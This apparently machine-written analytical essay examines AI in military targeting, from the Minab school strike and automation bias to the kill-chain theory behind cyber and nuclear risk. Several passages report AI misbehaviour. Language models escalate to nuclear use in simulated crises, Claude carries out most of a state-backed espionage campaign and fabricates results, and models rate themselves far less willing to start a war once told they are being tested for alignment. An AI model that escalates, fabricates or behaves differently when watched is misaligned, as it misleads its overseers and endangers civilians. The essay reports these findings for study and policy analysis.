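Speed explains only part of this. The school was a fixed site that had been on file for years, and planners had weeks to prepare the opening strikes. An extra 20 minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 333 hours of work, less than a shift and a half for the 20 reviewers in the example above. Commanders could have found that time if they had insisted on the check.

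They also had fewer people responsible for preventing civilian harm. In 2022 the Pentagon had launched a programme to reduce such harm, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites current and former officials who said the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the following year. That is plausible, although nobody can say whether its staff would have caught this error.

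Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 182. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* gives at least 165, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives at least 175. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The preface to Boothby's *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) gives 168 as the total, so some accounts may have confused the number of children with the total. Bloomberg reported that at least 123 children died.

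### Human error or overreliance on AI?

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people. They said the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, but this target came from a list that analysts had compiled over decades. Albergotti argued that software would probably have done better, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

In September, Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review of a strike on an Iranian school cited overreliance on AI. The headline of Erfan's (2026) summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes too far, because the investigators also cited flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts. According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language summary, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), the overreliance consisted of some Central Command staff expecting Palantir's MSS to flag outdated or inconsistent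 information about potential targets. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it.

The March and September accounts are compatible. Analysts left wrong information in the database, and other people later assumed the software would catch it. Psychologists call this an error of omission, a form of automation bias in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The error is hard for the person making it to notice because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

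CNN's account is harder to reconcile with the other report, because if staff ignored alerts about old intelligence, they would have been disregarding software rather than relying on it. The reports could both be true if the alerts came from a different program or went to different people. Sources also disagree about how the school became a target. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, writes that Maven recommended the site, while Pentagon officials insist that Maven doesn't select targets independently.

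The review might settle these questions, but the Pentagon was still withholding it in late October. An official told CNN that investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April and that the delay came from a need to examine failures going back years, according to the California television station KEYT. In May the head of Central Command said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

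Central Command has meanwhile changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), summarising another Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes to MSS. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still can't correct the official database. Staff use more public information and follow stricter rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

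These changes give MSS the function that some staff wrongly believed it already had. They should catch more errors, but they also give staff better reason to relax when no warning appears. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

### The West Point experiment

Training might help reviewers resist that temptation. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues had 236 US Army cadets at West Point classify pictures of aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets had seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested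 or still in training. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated members of the public, aged 25 or under and from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval | 4.4–12.1% | 15.0–21.3% |
| Changed answer, source "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, source "still in training" | 4.6% | 11.4% |

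The first two rows cover easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture. The estimates adjust for age, sex, attitudes to AI, AI background and skill in the practice rounds. The cadets' adjusted odds of following a wrong recommendation were about 60% lower than the public's. The cadets also responded to information about how well tested the source was, which made almost no difference to the public.

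The experiment can't show that military training was the reason. The two surveys were three years apart, during which exposure to AI grew, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Participants also took a picture quiz without the pressure of a commander waiting for their answer.

Both groups also appear to have rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure seems to include people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change. It may therefore not reflect strong distrust. The paper counts 516 trials, close to the 524 or so expected if every easy round with AI advice were included (five rounds for each of 236 cadets, with advice in four of the nine conditions).

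A bigger limitation when applying the study to Minab is that its design could detect people who followed bad advice but not people who failed to act because no warning came. The researchers also accept that a well-trained officer can make mistakes if standing procedures require more trust in the software than it deserves.

### Davidovic's case against language-model agents

Training reviewers makes sense only if they still have something to judge. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) that they no longer will once agents built on language models combine the intelligence. These agents plan their own steps, use tools such as sensors and databases, check the results and repeat the process until they reach their goal.

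In one of her examples, a commander says that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks which one. The agent chooses which cameras to check, which of two conflicting readings to rely on, how much evidence is enough and whether to ask a person anything. It splits the commander's aim into smaller goals and reorders them as events change. Its memory of earlier missions can also lead it to respond differently to two situations that look identical to an observer.

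Under Davidovic's modest standard, human judgement must be a key part of the explanation of why one target was hit rather than another. She argues that it falls short when AI agents have made the choices that matter most.

Davidovic compares the officer who still makes the final decision to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police withheld evidence of his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the withheld evidence explains the mistake.

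People also exercise judgement when they build and test an agent. She agrees that humans needn't decide every step, but thinks that when an agent sets its own sub-goals, it ends up too far from what its developers and commanders intended for their judgement to explain the result. She thinks live supervision is little better, because no person could follow so many steps and supervisors would need another AI to interpret the first. They would then be judging whether the agents were working properly rather than whether to strike.

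The prosecutor comparison fits Minab well, but this is a problem for an argument about agents in particular, because there an unlinked tool was enough to keep the analyst's note from commanders. Officers have always approved targets based on what their staff chose to show them, and an agent that searched widely might have found the school. Davidovic's argument is stronger when applied to investigations afterwards. Investigators could trace where the 2019 note went, but they may not be able to reconstruct why an agent discarded a report unless it keeps auditable records.

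She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents, although the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for their use "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". She considers a ban unrealistic and instead recommends tougher testing, controls that do not depend on a language model's interpretation, and limits on how far human judgement can be from the outcome. She warns that insisting on a nominal human sign-off could distract governments from these measures.

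### What the rules cover

The Pentagon's main rule on the subject is Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force with autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. Oliverio (2026) still cited the 2023 version in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, a report on a congressional hearing in September 2026.

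The directive is about weapons, so on a plain reading it doesn't cover MSS, which recommends targets and passes on orders while a person makes the formal decision and a separate weapon carries it out. A Tomahawk that flies exactly where an officer sent it can comply with the directive and still hit a school. At the hearing, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told lawmakers that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". A political declaration that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024 covers military AI more broadly and calls for states to train staff against automation bias, but it isn't legally binding.

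Humanitarian law applies whatever software an armed force uses. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, so the law requires less of a ship's captain with four minutes to decide than of planners with several weeks.

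The planners at Minab had time, a fixed target and satellites that could photograph it. Joseph Orenstein's legal analysis, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), concludes that failing to obtain current intelligence under those conditions itself violated Article 57. That seems right on the published facts, since a web search would have given the planners reason for concern.

It is harder to say whether anyone committed a war crime. Amnesty International (2026) called for a war-crime investigation, and the UN mission concluded that the United States had committed war crimes. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission needed to say more to make a convincing case, and Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the mission's reasoning. A state can breach the duty to verify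 through carelessness, but convicting a person generally requires proof of what that person knew or intended. Evidence that staff relied on Maven to flag old data therefore helps show that the United States failed to verify the target, but it could also help an officer argue that the mistake was honest.

Under international law, the United States is responsible for what its forces do, no matter which office or program was at fault. It has not officially accepted responsibility, although the head of Central Command testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

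Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert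 Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026).

Even if Anthropic had won those assurances, the one on autonomous weapons would not have covered a strike like Minab. It concerned weapons that attack without a person deciding to, so Claude could still have summarised the intelligence for an officer who then approved the target.

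## When both sides speed up: broken chains, escalation and nuclear risk

Defenders use the kill chain too, because breaking one step is enough to stop a strike. If each of the six steps works 90% of the time, the whole chain works about 53% of the time. If jamming cuts one step's success rate to 20%, the whole chain's rate falls to 12%. A kill web would offer a second route for the jammed step, but if that route also worked only 20% of the time, the overall rate would recover only to 21%.

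### System destruction warfare

The Chinese military has built a theory of victory on this idea. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018), a RAND study of Chinese military writing, describes how the People's Liberation Army (PLA) came to see war as a contest between systems of sensors, headquarters, networks and weapons. PLA writers had watched the American-led wars of 1991 and 1999 and concluded that a force can paralyse an enemy's system without destroying its army in the field.

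Their top target is the flow of information, above all the data links into headquarters. Their second is the set of functions the system can't do without, such as command, reconnaissance and firepower. Their third is the physical networks that perform those functions, which would take many precise strikes. Their last is timing. If the PLA destroys a weapon just before it receives its orders, the enemy has to notice the loss, choose another weapon and start the process again. Engstrom adds that PLA writers still debated this order and that many of the capabilities they described did not yet exist.

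Newer American accounts keep the theory but differ on emphasis. In a 2023 paper for the Mitchell Institute, Penney puts key sensors and aircraft first and data links second. Wuthnow, of the US National Defense University, points out in a briefing that the theory assumes China's own system keeps working. That is a large assumption, since the PLA would also depend on satellites and data links.

Penney warns that losing data links could nearly paralyse current American operations. If jamming cut off the feeds in the earlier worked example and staff had to work by hand, the 53-minute strike could take 180 minutes again. That is no slower than a force that had never sped up, which the jamming would not affect, provided the staff remembered the old methods. But the faster force would miss a launcher that stays in place for an hour, which it could have hit with the feeds working.

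An enemy can also corrupt the information passing through the chain without attacking the links themselves. Decoys and camouflage can repeatedly force a chain back to an earlier step. Penney told reporters that relying wholly on AI to rank targets could make the Air Force predictable once an enemy understood the algorithm, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. She wants human battle managers to keep making some choices that the software would not.

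### The cyber kill chain

In 2011 the Lockheed Martin analysts Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin applied the same logic to computer intrusions. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* adapts the military's six steps into seven stages of an intrusion: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. An intruder must complete all seven, so blocking any one stops the attempt. The analysts used this to dispute the common view that attackers have a built-in advantage. If an intruder returns with one new tool but reuses everything else, defenders have several familiar places to block the attack.

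AI developers now use the stages of an attack to identify where AI makes it easier. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) draws on more than 12,000 real cases of attempted AI use to look for bottlenecks, the stages that had taken attackers the most time or skill. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case that year in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a handful. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people approved the main steps. It also made up some results, so the operators had to check its output. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts the company banned. The share Anthropic rated medium risk or higher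 rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year, and attackers increasingly used AI after they had got in. These figures cover only the attackers Anthropic caught, and the risk ratings come from its own method.

### Hyperwar and flash war

The espionage campaign ran at several operations a second at its peak, far too fast for anyone to approve each one. Some military writers expect the same of war in general. In 2017 John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, the founder of an AI company, called this "hyperwar", meaning fighting in which machines run almost the whole cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and people make hardly any of the decisions.

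The same year, Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* reported a similar idea among Chinese military thinkers. They expected combat to reach a point, the "singularity" of the title, when people could no longer keep up and would have to leave many decisions to machines. Chinese writers call the broader change "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI becomes as central to fighting as information networks are now.

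Deciding faster gains little if the missile then takes 20 minutes to arrive, but it may determine the outcome in jamming, computer attacks and missile defence, where the effect can follow within seconds. James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies writing for CSIS, objects that enthusiasts for speed overlook the "orienting" part of the cycle, in which people work out what a situation means. He thinks faster machines make human judgement more important, because small tactical decisions can have strategic effects.

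Scharre's "flash war" is a narrower claim, about an accident. He compares it with the US stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010. A large automated sale in a falling market set off frantic trading among other programs. According to the regulators' report, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 futures contracts in 14 seconds, mostly passing them back and forth. The exchange then paused trading in those contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. For the same thing to happen between armed forces, four things would have to be true:

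1. The opposing systems react to each other.
2. They have authority to fire.
3. They act before people can intervene.
4. No circuit breaker, like the exchange's pause, exists to stop them.

Military systems do react to each other, most quickly in air defence and jamming. But armed forces hide what they are doing, whereas trading programs all see the same prices. A military system would often be reacting to a guess about the other side, which makes a runaway exchange harder to predict and a mistaken first shot easier to imagine.

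Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can shoot down incoming missiles or aircraft by themselves while a person supervises. These weapons can make mistakes quickly, as the Patriot did in 2003, but in that case no machine on the other side fired back. A flash war would require both sides to automate retaliation as well as defence. Penney describes one pressure to do so. F-16s could circle over the Middle East while they waited for permission to attack, but near Taiwan they would probably be shot down while waiting.

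People would usually have time to intervene if the next move required an aircraft or a long-range missile, since these take many minutes to arrive. They would have far less time in a fight between computer networks or between drones and ships at close range. Even a long delay helps only if people use it to reconsider. Mistakes in war are also harder to undo than those in the flash crash, after which the exchanges cancelled thousands of the worst trades.

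Armed forces have no good equivalent of the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange. Buyers and sellers both have to obey the exchange, but no one has such authority over two states at war. Each state can restrict its own systems, for instance by limiting how many shots they fire before a person has to renew permission. Leaders can also telephone each other, but the other side may not answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

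A flash skirmish is plausible under current practice, but a flash war is much less so because political leaders still decide whether to send the next wave of aircraft or missiles. They would have to decide without knowing whether the other side had intended the first exchange.

### Language models in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) built that uncertainty into a game. Three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

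At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose to give way. GPT-5.2 lost all its games against other models when there was no deadline but won 75% of those with a deadline. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser step, which the accident rule escalated to all-out war.

This is partly because of the game's rules. Territory moved towards the side that had escalated further, and a large enough gain won the game, so a restrained player was likely to lose. GPT-5.2's games with and without deadlines also involved different kinds of crisis, so it is hard to know how much the deadline itself mattered. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all the patterns firmly.

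*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used separate multiple-choice questions instead of a continuing game. It put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, varying the country and wording and asking every version five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but the models threatened to use them in 8–22%. When asked the same escalation question five times, models gave the same answer every time on only 43% of questions, and on 24% they chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

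These results conflict less than they appear to. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include nuclear use. The scoring and the pressure of a continuing crisis could explain much of the remaining gap. Models have also escalated in other experiments. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises one with five models in 2024 and another with 12 in 2025.

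None of this shows how a model would affect a real crisis. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios, so we can't tell whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders would have been. Jensen and colleagues also left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information. Neither study had a human commander receive a model's advice and decide whether to follow it.

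The wording of the test also affects the results. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 21, but it fell to 7 when he added one sentence telling the models they were being tested for alignment with human values. A reassuring score on a safety test may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model would behave in a military headquarters.

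### Hunting nuclear launchers

Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. Even without controlling any weapon, AI could make nuclear war more likely if it helps one side find the other's nuclear weapons.

Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that accurate weapons and better sensors had weakened the two main ways of protecting a nuclear force, which are to harden it and to hide it. Mobile launchers rely on hiding. Suppose one parks in a new spot for 40 minutes, and the attacker's stages add up as follows:

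| Stage | Slow processing (minutes) | Fast processing (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 15 | 15 |
| Processing | 20 | 1 |
| Missile flight | 15 | 15 |
| **Total** | **50** | **31** |

Fast processing makes the whole chain only 1.6 times faster, but the missile then lands nine minutes before the launcher leaves instead of ten minutes after. Because the launcher leaves on a schedule, a strike that was certain to miss will probably hit.

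A government that fears this has several ways to respond, and some are dangerous. It could let lower-ranking commanders launch without waiting for the capital, or plan to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack. In the example, it would have at most 15 minutes between launch and impact to decide whether the warning was real. Leaders who expected to lose their weapons might even fire before any warning came.

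Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn warned in the RAND study *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that AI could undermine stability if a state merely believed that its forces had become vulnerable. An opponent would find it hard to prove that its own software was less capable than feared. Missiles such as China's truck-mounted DF-26 add to the problem because they can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. An American hunt for conventional launchers could therefore look to Beijing like the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

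Automating the response would bring its own risks. Johnson points out that there is hardly any real data on nuclear war, so developers would have to train a system on simulations, and a false alarm could set off escalation. Automation is also strategically tempting. Payne cites a 2025 study by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz that found automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them.

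Safer responses lengthen the attacker's chain or leave less time to complete it. With fast processing, the chain takes 31 minutes, so the launcher escapes by one minute if it stays for 30 minutes instead of 40. If decoys add ten minutes of checking, the chain takes 41 minutes, and the launcher escapes even if it stays for 40. Missile submarines are harder to find because radar and light don't travel far through seawater, so detection could take weeks or never succeed.

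The attacker also has to destroy nearly everything at once. If it has a 95% chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, and the chances are independent, it has only a 36% chance of destroying all 20. A missile from even one surviving launcher could destroy a city. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in Foreign Affairs in 2025 that this need for near-perfect success makes AI unlikely to end nuclear deterrence soon. Their argument seems persuasive for states with many launchers and well-hidden submarines.

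A state such as North Korea, with a smaller arsenal and no proven missile submarine force, has more reason to worry. Its best protection would be to scatter its launchers early in a crisis. But satellites would probably show them leaving their bases, and the other side could mistake the move for preparation to fire.
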